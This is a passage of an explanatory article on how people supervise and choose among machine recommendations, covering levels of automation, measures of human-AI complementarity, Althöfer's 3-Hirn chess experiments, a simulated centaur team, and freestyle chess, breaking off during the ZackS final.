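# Human supervision of AI recommendations: how people set strategy and choose among machine suggestions

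## What a person does when a machine recommends

In human supervision of AI recommendations, a machine proposes an answer, a score or an action, and a person decides what to do with it. A radiologist reads a scan alongside software that marks suspicious areas, a judge receives a risk score before a bail hearing, and a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested line of code. A *recommendation* is anything the machine proposes that a person may accept, change or reject. The *supervisor* is the person who directs the machine or has the final say. Researchers study when the supervisor's judgement makes the result better or worse.

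### The jobs inside one decision

A man comes to his doctor short of breath. She enters his symptoms, age and test results into a diagnostic program, which returns a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Using the program involves several different jobs for the doctor.

The doctor starts by *setting the goal* of the consultation, before she types anything. She may want to find the most likely cause or to make sure she doesn't miss a lethal one, and these goals can call for different tests. For example, a chest infection may be the most likely explanation while a blood clot in the lung is the most dangerous. She is also *directing the search* when she influences what the program examines, for instance by entering the patient's long flight last week or asking for a closer look at the heart. A candidate is any option under consideration. The program does most of the work of *producing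 candidates*, though the doctor may add a cause missing from its list.

*Choosing* is picking one candidate to act on. *Checking* is gathering evidence about a candidate from a source other than the program's output, such as a blood test or a scan. *Overriding* is deciding against the recommendation, as when the program ranks infection first and proposes antibiotics, but the doctor sends the patient for a scan instead.

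The jobs overlap in practice, but a person can do one well and fail at another. A doctor with excellent judgement about the listed causes will still miss one that nobody listed. Choosing also differs from overriding because it has no default. A doctor shown three equally ranked candidates has to pick one, whereas a doctor given a single recommendation in effect accepts it by doing nothing.

### Levels of automation

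Engineers considered how to divide such jobs long before diagnostic software was common. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach, so they set out the intermediate arrangements between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Their original table ran to three pages, but later writers mostly cite a condensed list of ten levels, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce and criticise in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The right-hand column of the table below adds what each level leaves to the person.

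| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers every option | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Offers a few options | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or finding another |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion once the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | Stopping it in time |
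| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reviewing afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing within this step |

The doctor's program is at level 3 if it lists a handful of causes and at level 4 if it names one. Levels 2 to 4 describe who produces the candidates and how many the person sees. At levels 5 and 6, the person can only override the machine, and from level 7 upwards they can only check what it did afterwards.

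The scale does not include setting the goal because the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues point out. Sheridan and Verplank broke that step into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person what happened. Only the human could request options and only the computer could report what happened, so the scheme assumed that a person starts the activity and then watches it. Later researchers extended the levels to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan said he was surprised by how seriously people took them.

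Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels of automation form a ladder. If a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the filtering may affect the decision more than the final choice does, even though offering options seems a lesser function than selecting one. A program that shows a doctor three of forty possible causes has already rejected thirty-seven, yet it would count as a low level of automation.

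In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed part of this problem by replacing the single rating for a whole system with one for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The diagnostic program might collect laboratory results and compute probabilities with no human involvement, offer a few options for the decision, and have no part in the treatment. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so using the program changes the doctor's job as well as lightening it. Johnson and colleagues think the revision still leaves out how the person and the machine depend on each other while the work is going on.

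Designers still use the old ten-level scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to 36 papers on software in which a person and a program explore data together through charts. Those papers covered only five of the levels. In 20 papers, the program offers a few options, so choosing from a short list is the most common arrangement in that field.

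*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and names each level after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations. The level is a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can make a capable agent stop for feedback at regular intervals, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises.

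### Person alone, machine alone, team

None of these scales measures whether a given division of labour works. Testing that requires measuring performance on the same cases by the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together, but many claims that AI is helpful rely on only two of these measurements.

In an example with invented figures, the doctor and the program separately diagnose the same 100 patients, and the true causes later become known.

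| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Of 100 cases, the doctor alone gets 70 right and the program alone gets 85. Now she sees the program's answer before deciding. In the 62 cases where both are right, she keeps the shared answer, and in the 7 where both are wrong, the diagnosis stays wrong. In the 23 cases where only the program is right, she takes its answer in 15 and keeps her own in 8. In the 8 where only she is right, she keeps her answer in 3 and switches to the program's in 5. Together they therefore get 62 + 15 + 3 = 80 right.

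The program has helped the doctor, who gains 10 correct diagnoses. The doctor has not helped the program, since the hospital would have had 5 more correct diagnoses by using its answers unread. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, give the two comparisons as formulas. With P for performance, H for the human and A for the artificial system:

- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H), here 80 − 70 = +10;
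- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, here 80 − 85 = −5.

*Complementarity* means that the second quantity is positive: person and machine together do better than the better of the two alone. When the machine is the stronger party, this requires the person's overrides to correct more errors than they introduce. The doctor corrected 3 of the program's errors and spoiled 8 of its right answers, a net loss of 5. Had she corrected 6 and spoiled 2, the team would have reached 89. She would have scored 70 on her own in either case, so skill at the task and skill at supervising are separate things to measure.

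Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that, on average across many experiments, people with AI did better than people without it but no better than the better of the two working alone. Some studies can't make the second comparison because the machine has no score of its own. A study of how much a trainee learns from the program, for example, can establish augmentation at most.

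The doctor's two kinds of mistake resemble *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against the available evidence, and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice that is more accurate than one's own judgement. Counting wrong decisions cannot establish either tendency, because a doctor may have good reasons for following a wrong recommendation. A later discussion of why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice covers the experiments that try to isolate the two tendencies.

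### Chess engines and the Elo rating

Much of the evidence on supervision comes from chess, where people have worked with strong programs for decades. A chess *engine* is a program that takes a position and returns a move with a numerical evaluation. Its *search* generates the possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. Its *evaluation* scores the positions where the search stops, traditionally in pawns, and a positive score means White has the advantage.

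This example shows how the two combine. White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black's possible replies leave White either 0.5 pawns ahead or 2 pawns behind. After the second, they leave White either 0.2 or 0.1 pawns ahead. Black will presumably pick the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −2 and the second +0.1, and the engine recommends the second. Real engines repeat this reasoning over millions of positions.

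Chess engines have to stop searching somewhere. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side give 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and three moves by each side give 729 million. Engines therefore follow promising lines further and drop others early. Claude Shannon distinguished this selective approach from uniform search in 1950. With more time an engine can search deeper, but its evaluation at the limit of the search is still an estimate. If the search ends one move before White loses the queen, that estimate can be badly wrong. Among newer systems, AlphaZero learned its evaluation from experience and kept an explicit search, while Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2024 system that reached grandmaster level without one.

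Playing strength has a common measure, the *Elo rating*. A win counts 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of d = 200 gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. This means about 76 points from 100 games, usually with fewer than 76 wins because draws also earn points. An advantage of 400 gives about 0.91. Only the difference counts, so 1500 against 1300 has the same expected score as 2700 against 2500.

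The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. If a player and engine working together score 64 per cent against the same engine playing alone, they have performed about 100 points better than the engine, and this difference directly measures complementarity. Short matches are weak evidence, however. If two exactly equal opponents played ten games without a draw, each would have a 38 per cent chance of scoring six or more.

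### What chess can and cannot stand in for

Chess suits the three baselines unusually well. Every game ends in a score, people and engines have ratings from many earlier games, and a stronger engine can check a disputed move afterwards. Researchers can also study one supervisory job at a time, as in the 3-Hirn experiments, where a human player chose between the moves of two programs. Researchers have used these advantages less than one might expect. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Only seven evaluated whether people and machines complement each other, and none of the seven involved a language model.

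Other work differs from chess in ways that matter for supervision. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, but the diagnostic program has only what the doctor entered and may lack the fact that would settle the case. A chess game has a result within hours, while a doctor may never learn the true cause of an illness, since a patient who recovers might have recovered under a different diagnosis. Most importantly, all chess players share the goal of checkmate, whereas the doctor has to weigh a missed clot against an unnecessary scan, and her patient may weigh them differently. Findings from chess are therefore most relevant to choosing among suggestions, directing the search and overriding the machine, and have little relevance to setting the goal.

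## Choosing between the moves of two chess programs

From 1985 to 1997, the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer ran experiments in which he chose between the moves of two chess programs (Althöfer, 2018, *Computer-Aided Game Play and Computer Cheating*). He called the setup *3-Hirn*, or "triple brain", because each team consists of two computers and one human. The human, or "coordinator", never proposes a move and cannot reject both programs' moves, so 3-Hirn tests choosing almost separately from a supervisor's other jobs.

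### How 3-Hirn works

Chess computers of the early 1980s handled immediate threats well but moved without a plan when the opponent gave them nothing to react to. Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"*, cites a four-game match in 1984 between David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), and Cray Blitz, the computer world champion. Levy kept the positions closed and waited until the machine had weakened itself with aimless moves and he could win easily. Althöfer thought the machine would have done much better if somebody had given it a plan in those phases.

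Althöfer took his method from architecture, where the client for a football stadium invites designs from several architects and a jury selects one. He wanted a similar jury to choose between chess programs' moves. He expected the jury to be a program eventually, but he did not yet know what criteria it should apply, so he used a person for the time being.

For each move, the team follows the same steps:

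1. The coordinator enters the position into both computers and starts them.
2. He stops them when he thinks they have had enough time. Althöfer gave them longer in positions full of tactical threats, and in 1985 he did not look at their current candidates before stopping them.
3. If both computers propose the same move, he must play it.
4. If they propose different moves, he plays one of the two. He may not play a third.

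The last rule keeps the coordinator from rescuing a position that both programs misjudge, but also from playing a blunder that neither proposed. Althöfer left short-range tactics to the programs and handled long-range strategy himself.

He later estimated that programs of equal strength propose different moves in about 40 per cent of positions. In a 40-move game, the coordinator therefore chooses about 16 moves and has no say in the other 24.

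### The game against Axel Boldt

For the first tests, Althöfer used Mephisto II and Mephisto III, two portable chess computers of middling strength. They had the same programmer, but Mephisto II played solidly and Mephisto III took risks. The team played 20 games against eight club players from his region. Althöfer published both computers' proposals at every move for one of the games, played against Axel Boldt.

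The computers disagreed on 21 of the 33 moves. Althöfer followed Mephisto II on 13 of them and Mephisto III on 8. His policy throughout the tournament was to take the sharper move, the one that led to more immediate conflict.

This policy won a pawn at each of moves 12, 13 and 14. Mephisto III proposed the first and third captures and Mephisto II the second, and each time the other computer proposed a quieter move. Neither machine would have played the whole sequence alone. Althöfer combined their proposals again at moves 23 and 24. At move 23, Mephisto III proposed taking a pawn with the queen, and Mephisto II proposed a bishop move to the centre. Althöfer took the pawn, then played the bishop move when Mephisto II proposed it again at move 24.

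By then the team had two extra pawns and, in Althöfer's judgement, a winning position, but Boldt had a strong attack on the square g2, in front of the white king. According to Althöfer's later analysis, a quiet rook move at move 25 would have won at once. Mephisto II proposed taking another pawn, and Mephisto III proposed a knight check. Althöfer could not have played the rook move even if he had seen it, because the rules only let him choose between the programs' proposals.

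His own error came at move 28. Mephisto II proposed moving a knight back to c4, and Mephisto III proposed bringing the queen back to h4. Althöfer chose the knight move and overlooked that Boldt could take the knight with his queen, giving up the queen because he threatened mate on g2. Mephisto II then proposed recapturing the queen. Althöfer followed Mephisto III instead, but it was too late, and he resigned five moves later. If he had brought his queen back at move 28, the position would have been unclear.

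The two mistakes have different remedies. At move 25 neither program proposed the winning move, so even a better coordinator could not have played it under the rules, but a third program might have proposed it. At move 28 Mephisto III proposed a sound move, but Althöfer chose the other program's move. He had relied on the computers to catch tactical problems, but the queen sacrifice was deeper than they could search. Mephisto III's move avoided it, perhaps by luck.

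### Results from 1985 to 1995

In the first tournament the team won 7 games and lost 13, but it played far better than its two computers would have alone. In *AEGON news 2*, the chess programmer Chris Whittington (1996) gives the team's *performance rating* in these games as 1720, which is the rating at which the Elo formula predicts the score the team actually made. The computers were rated about 1500. By the same formula, a team that performs at 1720 and scores 7 points from 20 games has faced opponents rated about 1830 on average. A program rated 1500 would score only 2 or 3 points on average in 20 games against them.

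Althöfer's own rating was about 1900 to 1950 in these years, however, so he could have expected 12 or 13 points without the computers. The 1985 team was therefore stronger than its programs but weaker than Althöfer alone. The last column of the table applies the test for complementarity by comparing the team with either Althöfer or the programs, whichever was stronger. It takes Althöfer's rating as 1925, and the other figures come from Whittington's list.

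| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Opponents | Games | Team's performance | Difference from the better of person and programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | −205 |
| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | +175 |
| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | An international master rated 2400 | 8 | 2250 | +160 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | +240 |
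| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | People at the AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | +140 |
| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | +290 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | Grandmaster Lutz, rated 2575 | 8 | 2525 | +75 |

In every row from 1987 onwards, the team did better than either Althöfer or the programs. By 1992 Althöfer, who had never reached a rating of 2000 on his own, was getting grandmaster-level results with the programs. Whittington put the gain at 200 to 300 points over the average of the two programs, and Althöfer put it at about 200 points over the computers playing alone.

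Whittington also warned about the small samples. The Elo formula shows how much they matter. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the 95 per cent margin of error on a performance rating is roughly

margin = 1.96 × 695 × s / √n,

where n is the number of games and s is the standard deviation of a single result. For evenly matched opponents s is 0.5 if no game is drawn and about 0.35 if half of them are.

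| Games | Margin with no draws | Margin with half the games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±280 | ±200 |
| 8 | ±240 | ±170 |
| 20 | ±150 | ±110 |
| 25 | ±140 | ±100 |

A single six-game tournament therefore provides almost no evidence for or against a gain of 200 points. But the results from 1987 to 1995 together cover 73 games. Weighted by games, they average about 190 points above the better of person and programs, with a margin of error of about 80 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain them.

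The evidence has other weaknesses besides sampling error. The programs did not play the same opponents on their own, so their baseline ratings come from elsewhere. For the early computers, the source was a Swedish list of chess computers, and a program with 2250 points on that list might perform at 2150 or 2350 against human masters. Whittington's list also has at least one doubtful entry. It records the opponents at the 1994 Clodra tournament as humans, but Althöfer describes a field of three people and eight programs besides his own team.

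The cleanest test would have been a match between the team and one of its own programs. A German chess magazine proposed one in about 1998. Althöfer (1999) recalls in *Re: Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez* that he accepted and sent concrete terms, but that the magazine did not respond.

### What the coordinator added

Switching between two programs might change the standard of play even if the choices involved no skill. It could help if one program's good moves sometimes replaced the other's bad ones, or hurt if the team kept abandoning one program's idea for the other's. Althöfer tested this in 1988 by flipping a coin to choose between the moves of two commercial programs, Rebel 5 and Novag Forte A. The coin-flipping team played 16 games against each program, drawing 8–8 with Rebel 5 and beating Forte A by 8.5 to 7.5.

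Althöfer had expected the coin to weaken the play, but it made no visible difference. The margin of error on 32 games is about 120 rating points either way, so a modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. But a gain of 200 rating points would have produced a score of about 24 out of 32, and the coin-flipping team scored 16.5. The benefit of 3-Hirn therefore seems to come from how the coordinator chooses. Althöfer thought the coin might still do harm with more specialised programs.

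Althöfer's own explanation was that he found plans in "strategically random" proposals. A program may propose a useful pawn advance on one move and something unrelated on the next. The coordinator can notice that the pawn advance fits a longer plan, choose it, and then wait for either program to propose the next step. Althöfer thought this worked especially well in endings where each side has one bishop and the two bishops are on different-coloured squares.

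Althöfer's best-documented example is a game from the Clodra tournament. The team had a very bad position against the program Schach 3.0, one that Althöfer thought most chess computers would have lost. At move 30 he chose to advance the pawn on the king's-side edge of the board one square, and at move 35 he chose to advance it again. A neighbouring pawn also advanced, and by move 44 the first pawn was giving check deep in Black's position. The team won, helped by Black's bad knight retreat at move 42. Althöfer wrote that any average program could have won after that retreat. He picked the example himself and did not say which program had proposed which move. In many games he was too busy operating two computers by hand to record this.

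Finding plans takes knowledge of chess, but Althöfer also relied on knowledge of the programs. In later games he read each program's evaluation and predicted line of play, and he preferred programs whose evaluations were reliable and comparable. If one program gives its move +0.3 and the other gives a different move +0.8, the second move looks better only if both programs use the scale in the same way. A coordinator who knows that the second program tends to score positions too high can discount its score.

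At the 1996 AEGON tournament, Althöfer did not know enough to do this. He used Rebel 7 and M-Chess 5 without practising with the pair, could not interpret M-Chess's values, and called the tournament terrible. Rebel 7 also competed on its own that year and scored 4½ points from six games. Althöfer blamed his lack of preparation and concluded that he had to test programs intensively before using them in a team. The hardware is another possible explanation. In a reply to Whittington, the programmer Stefan Meyer-Kahlen pointed out that Althöfer had run both programs on slow notebook computers.

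He also learned not to divide his choices evenly. In some games he took every disputed move from the same program. He was uneasy when one program was clearly stronger than the other, because whenever the weaker one proposed an attractive move, he wondered whether it contained a tactical mistake.

### Two moves from one program, and longer lists

In his first report, Althöfer wished for a chess computer that displayed several candidate moves instead of one. Later programs could do this, which led to a team with only one machine. The program shows its two best moves and the person, now called the boss, picks one. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Ingo Althöfer* lists his first article on this arrangement, "Doppelfritz mit Chef" ("Double Fritz with Boss", after the program Fritz), under October 1996.

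The change gives the person more choices, because two programs often recommend the same move, while one program's best and second-best moves always differ. This can be a disadvantage when only one move is good. If a player has to recapture a queen, for example, the second-best move is usually a disaster, but the person can still choose it. Both candidates also come from the same evaluation, so if the program misjudges a feature of the position, the error will affect both.

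Showing a second move also slows the program's search. A program looking only for the best move can drop an alternative as soon as it proves inferior, but finding the second-best move takes further search. During a four-game match in Chile in 1999 between the international master Rodrigo Vásquez and a team of Althöfer and Fritz 5, forum member Uri Blass argued that this slowdown could make Fritz miss good moves. He suggested asking for a second move only when the person disliked the first. Althöfer agreed that the slowdown would matter in some situations and encouraged him to test the idea.

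Blass added that without preparation he would fear being "counter productive" as the human partner. Althöfer called this a very good comment. He had arranged the match spontaneously and relied on opening databases more than a year old, whereas Vásquez had spent a night replaying games from Althöfer's book on 3-Hirn.

List-3-Hirn combines the two designs. Each of two programs lists its best few moves, and the person picks a move from either list. Althöfer (1998) reports that such a team, with himself as the human, beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 in eight games of shuffle chess. In shuffle chess the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Althöfer thought the team needed less preparation for it than for ordinary chess.

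A 5–3 score corresponds to a rating advantage of about 90 points, but in eight games without draws between equal players, each would have a 36 per cent chance of scoring 5 or more. The match is therefore weak evidence that the team was better than a grandmaster, though it is good evidence that it could compete with one. The result also doesn't show how much the longer lists helped and how much was due to the strength of the two programs. Althöfer nevertheless judged List-3-Hirn much stronger than one program with a boss, and he expected it to beat Fritz alone by about 6–2.

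Summing up the experiments, Althöfer (2000) claimed that an amateur can improve much stronger programs by "more than a class", which in chess is 200 rating points. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* extends the idea beyond chess to any task in which programs propose a few solutions and a person selects one, as people now do with lists of answers from language models. It cites the chess teams as evidence that such combinations perform well.

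### A team made entirely of programs

Althöfer used his knowledge of both chess and his programs in every choice, so his games cannot show how much each contributed to his success. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) separated the two in a simulation. A centaur is a chess team of people and engines in which a person makes the final choice. Shoresh and Loewenstein split the person's role into forming an opinion about the best move and judging whose opinion to trust, and gave each task to a different program.

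One adviser is Maia, a neural network that learned from human games and imitates a strong amateur rated about 1900. The other is Leela, a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither searches ahead. When they agree, the team plays their move. When they disagree, a third program, the manager, chooses between their moves. This is the 3-Hirn rule with a program as the coordinator. The team played against the engine Stockfish, which the researchers had weakened by restricting its search.

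As before, they define *synergy* by comparing a team with its better member. They measure performance as the expected score of a game, averaged over starting positions. Each team played 1,000 games, one with each colour from 500 openings, so the margins of error are far smaller than Althöfer's. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who makes the choices | What the manager uses | Score |
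|---|---|---|
| Nobody: Leela plays alone | – | 0.3515 |
| Nobody: Maia plays alone | – | 0.3995 |
| Expert, shallowest search | The position and both moves | 0.4775 |
| Expert, best result at any depth | The position and both moves | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | The position only | 0.5435 |
| Approximate oracle | Both moves and simulated continuations | 0.799 |

A manager that chose at random scored between Maia and Leela. This fits Althöfer's results with coin flips, in which mixing two programs did little by itself to improve play.

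The expert manager is another version of Stockfish. It evaluates both proposed moves and picks the one it rates higher. The trained manager started with no independent knowledge of chess. It chooses which adviser to follow based on the position, without seeing the proposed moves. To train it, the researchers took positions where the advisers disagreed and played out the rest of the game once from Maia's move and once from Leela's, with the current version of the manager making the later choices. They then trained the next version on the results.

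The expert added about 55 to 70 rating points to Maia's level, and the trained manager added about 100. Althöfer estimated that he added 200. The comparison is loose because his programs searched ahead and his opponents were mostly people, but it suggests that a selector can do better than the simulated managers did.

### Why a stronger expert hardly helped

At its greatest depth, the expert would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself, but as a manager it never got the team above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the expert evaluating each move as if it were going to play the rest of the game, even though Maia and Leela will propose all the later moves.

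In an example with invented figures, Maia proposes a sacrifice that wins if the next five moves are exactly right, and Leela proposes a simple move with a small advantage. The expert would find all five moves, so if the expert played on, the sacrifice would be worth 0.9 and the simple move 0.6. Maia and Leela would probably go wrong on the second move, so with them playing on, the sacrifice is worth 0.3 and the simple move 0.5. The expert picks the sacrifice, and the team does worse than it would have done with a manager who knew the team's limits. Shoresh and Loewenstein say the probable cause is the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining what it is like to know less.

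The problem arises because a chess game is a long series of dependent decisions. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that if there were only one decision to make, the expert would be the best possible manager. A doctor choosing between two readings of one scan is closer to that case than to a chess game, so the finding is no reason for her to distrust expertise.

The trained manager's success suggests that a selector can do well by considering when each adviser is reliable, without judging the advice itself. The experiment does not completely isolate the benefit of this approach, because the manager's training also reflected the mistakes that Maia and Leela make later in a game. It was trained on games that the actual team finished against the actual opponent. A manager with the same training that also saw the two moves might have scored even higher.

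The trained manager also learned something about chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that the network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, although nobody had shown it how the pieces move. They found no sign that it was predicting Maia's or Leela's moves. They conclude that a selector needs some knowledge of the subject, even if less than the advisers have. However, such weights are only indirect evidence of how a network reaches its decisions.

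A person would find it hard to copy the method. The researchers compared positions where the manager chose Maia with positions where it chose Leela, using features that chess players understand, such as the number of pieces left and how freely the king could move. The manager chose Maia somewhat more often late in the game and when the opponent had fewer attacking moves, but every difference was small. A simple weighted sum of the features chose the same adviser every time. A large network that combined the same features in more complicated ways scored 0.47, which still beat Maia alone. Older advice, such as trusting the machine on tactics and the human on pawn structure, did not fit these two advisers.

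### When one adviser is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three stronger versions of Leela and the same Maia. They also strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about one half. With the smallest gap between Leela and Maia, both the expert and the trained manager still scored higher than Leela alone, but the expert now did better. With the two larger gaps, neither manager improved on Leela alone. Knowing the advisers was therefore more useful than knowing chess only when the advisers were about equally strong.

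Part of the reason is that a manager can lose more by wrongly overriding Leela than it gains by doing so correctly. Suppose Maia and Leela disagree 100 times and Maia's move is better in only 5 cases. A manager that chooses Maia's move in 4 of those 5 cases, but also in 10 of the other 95, makes 10 choices worse and only 4 better, so it would have done better to follow Leela every time. The stronger Leela becomes, the more accurate the manager has to be to improve on Leela's choices.

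The oracle still did considerably better than Leela in all three unequal teams. It rarely chose the weaker adviser, and Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a few of Maia's moves mattered a great deal. Part of the oracle's advantage is unavailable to any real selector, because it plays both moves forward with a complete model of the opponent and can predict which mistakes the opponent will make. Its score of 0.799 in the equal team therefore shows that good choices were available, but even a person who judged every position well would score lower.

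Althöfer's situation differed from that of the unequal teams because his two programs were usually close in strength and he, the coordinator, was weaker than both. In 1995 he was about 500 points below his programs, yet the team performed 75 points above the stronger one. Eight games are too few, however, to rule out that he added nothing. The simulation did not include a selector who plays worse than both advisers but has a general education in chess.

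### From simulated managers to people

Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test any human managers, and a person differs from each of the managers they did test. The trained manager learned from a very large number of played-out disagreements with the same two advisers and the same opponent. By the end of 1996, Althöfer had coordinated about 130 games under tournament conditions, with programs from eight programmers or teams. These were too few for him to learn each program's strengths from results alone, so he also had to use his knowledge of chess and what the programs displayed about their reasoning. The trained manager had no access to those displays.

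The expert manager is also a poor model of a human expert because it cannot adjust its evaluation to the partners who will play the later moves. A grandmaster who has worked with the two programs might reject a brilliant sacrifice because she knows that neither would follow it up. Maia is an imperfect substitute for a human as well, because it matches the move a person played a little over half the time. In the simulated games it favored captures and checks, as people do, but it did not share their tendency to avoid moving pieces backwards.

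The evidence from 3-Hirn comes from real games, but they all had the same coordinator, who invented the method, chose the programs and practised with them. His failure with M-Chess suggests that the practice mattered. He believed that chess skill mattered too, and expected 3-Hirn to play much better with grandmasters who understood computer chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite contrary evidence from Krakowski and colleagues (2022), who found no correspondence between players' results in human tournaments and their results in freestyle tournaments, where competitors could use engines as they liked.

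In his first report, Althöfer proposed a way to compare two players' understanding of chess. They play against each other, each choosing between the moves of an identical pair of programs, so any lasting difference in score comes from their choices. The same design could settle whether chess strength or experience with the programs helps a 3-Hirn selector more, if a strong player who has never used the programs played a weaker player who has practised with them for months.

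## Directing what the machine examines

The coordinator of a 3-Hirn team chose between finished proposals. He decided how long the programs ran, but not which lines they searched. A supervisor can also intervene earlier by choosing what the machine examines, such as which lines a chess engine searches deeply or which questions and approaches AI agents pursue in research.

### Pruning and the horizon effect

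Engines drop some continuations early, which is called *pruning*. The table compares a search of all thirty moves at every turn (one move by one side) with a search that keeps only three candidates.

| Turns ahead | Sequences with 30 moves per turn | Sequences with 3 candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 9 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 81 |
| 6 | 729 million | 729 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 6,561 |

A computer with time to examine 729 million sequences can look six turns ahead if it considers every move, or eighteen if it keeps only three candidates at each turn. But a good move may be among those dropped. If each selection of three has a 95 per cent chance of including the best move, the best line has a 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, chance of being kept through six selections. Dropping one of the opponent's replies is especially risky, because a single overlooked defence can make a losing line look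 won.

Engines already prune heavily, so a person adds less by pruning than the table suggests. If a person cuts the candidates from thirty to three at the first move only, each remaining candidate gets ten times as much computing, but by the table's arithmetic this adds less than one turn of depth. A person gains more by playing out a promising line on the board and starting a new search where it ends. If the engine searches ten turns ahead and the person first plays out six turns, the new search reaches sixteen turns from the actual position, though only along that line.

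Extra depth helps against the *horizon effect*, the errors that come from stopping the search too soon. Suppose an engine looks five turns ahead, and Black is going to capture White's trapped bishop on the fourth turn. White can first give up a pawn that Black has to take. This uses two turns and delays the loss of the bishop to the sixth, beyond the end of the search. The engine therefore counts only the loss of the pawn and recommends the sacrifice, but White goes on to lose the bishop as well. A person who suspects this can play the sacrifice and Black's capture on the board, then search again from that position.

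### Two amateurs and three computers

In *freestyle* chess, players may use any help they like, including engines, databases and other people. The Playchess server hosted the first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament in 2005. Each player had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. A team called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8, each time a point ahead of the field. Many spectators assumed that a grandmaster was helping the team, and some suspected it was the former world champion Garry Kasparov.

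The team turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. They describe their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), which gives their US Chess Federation (USCF) ratings as 1685 and 1381. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives Stephen's rating as 1398. On the way to the final, they knocked out a grandmaster rated 2542, who also had a computer. Without computers, a player rated 1685 would expect to score less than one point in 100 games against him.

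They had three ordinary personal computers and mostly used two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They usually chose a move like this:

1. They picked candidates from their own experience of similar positions, or took moves on which the engines agreed. They usually kept three or fewer.
2. They divided the lines between them, and each explored his share with the engines.
3. When one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared what the different engines made of it.

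Cramton says the team's strengths included the ability to get past the horizon effect, opening preparation, and detailed knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. When ChessBase asked Stephen during the tournament about his chess credentials, he said he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server.

The method worked less well in very complicated positions. In the quarter-final against an international master with a computer, the team spent a long time considering a knight sacrifice but reached no conclusion. They played a different move that, in Cramton's view, probably left them in a losing position. In the next game they had the better position but argued over how to continue, missed the best move and lost their advantage.

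### The queen move in the final

In the final, ZackS played the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. The first two games were draws. For the third, Stephen chose an opening in which he had tested ideas in hundreds of engine games. At move 16 he made a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game several months earlier. By then the team had two minutes more on the clock than at the start, because each move added seconds, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

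In his preparation, Stephen had planned to move his queen to e3 at move 18, but when the team checked the position with the engines, they found that f4 was better because it kept Black's rook from becoming active.

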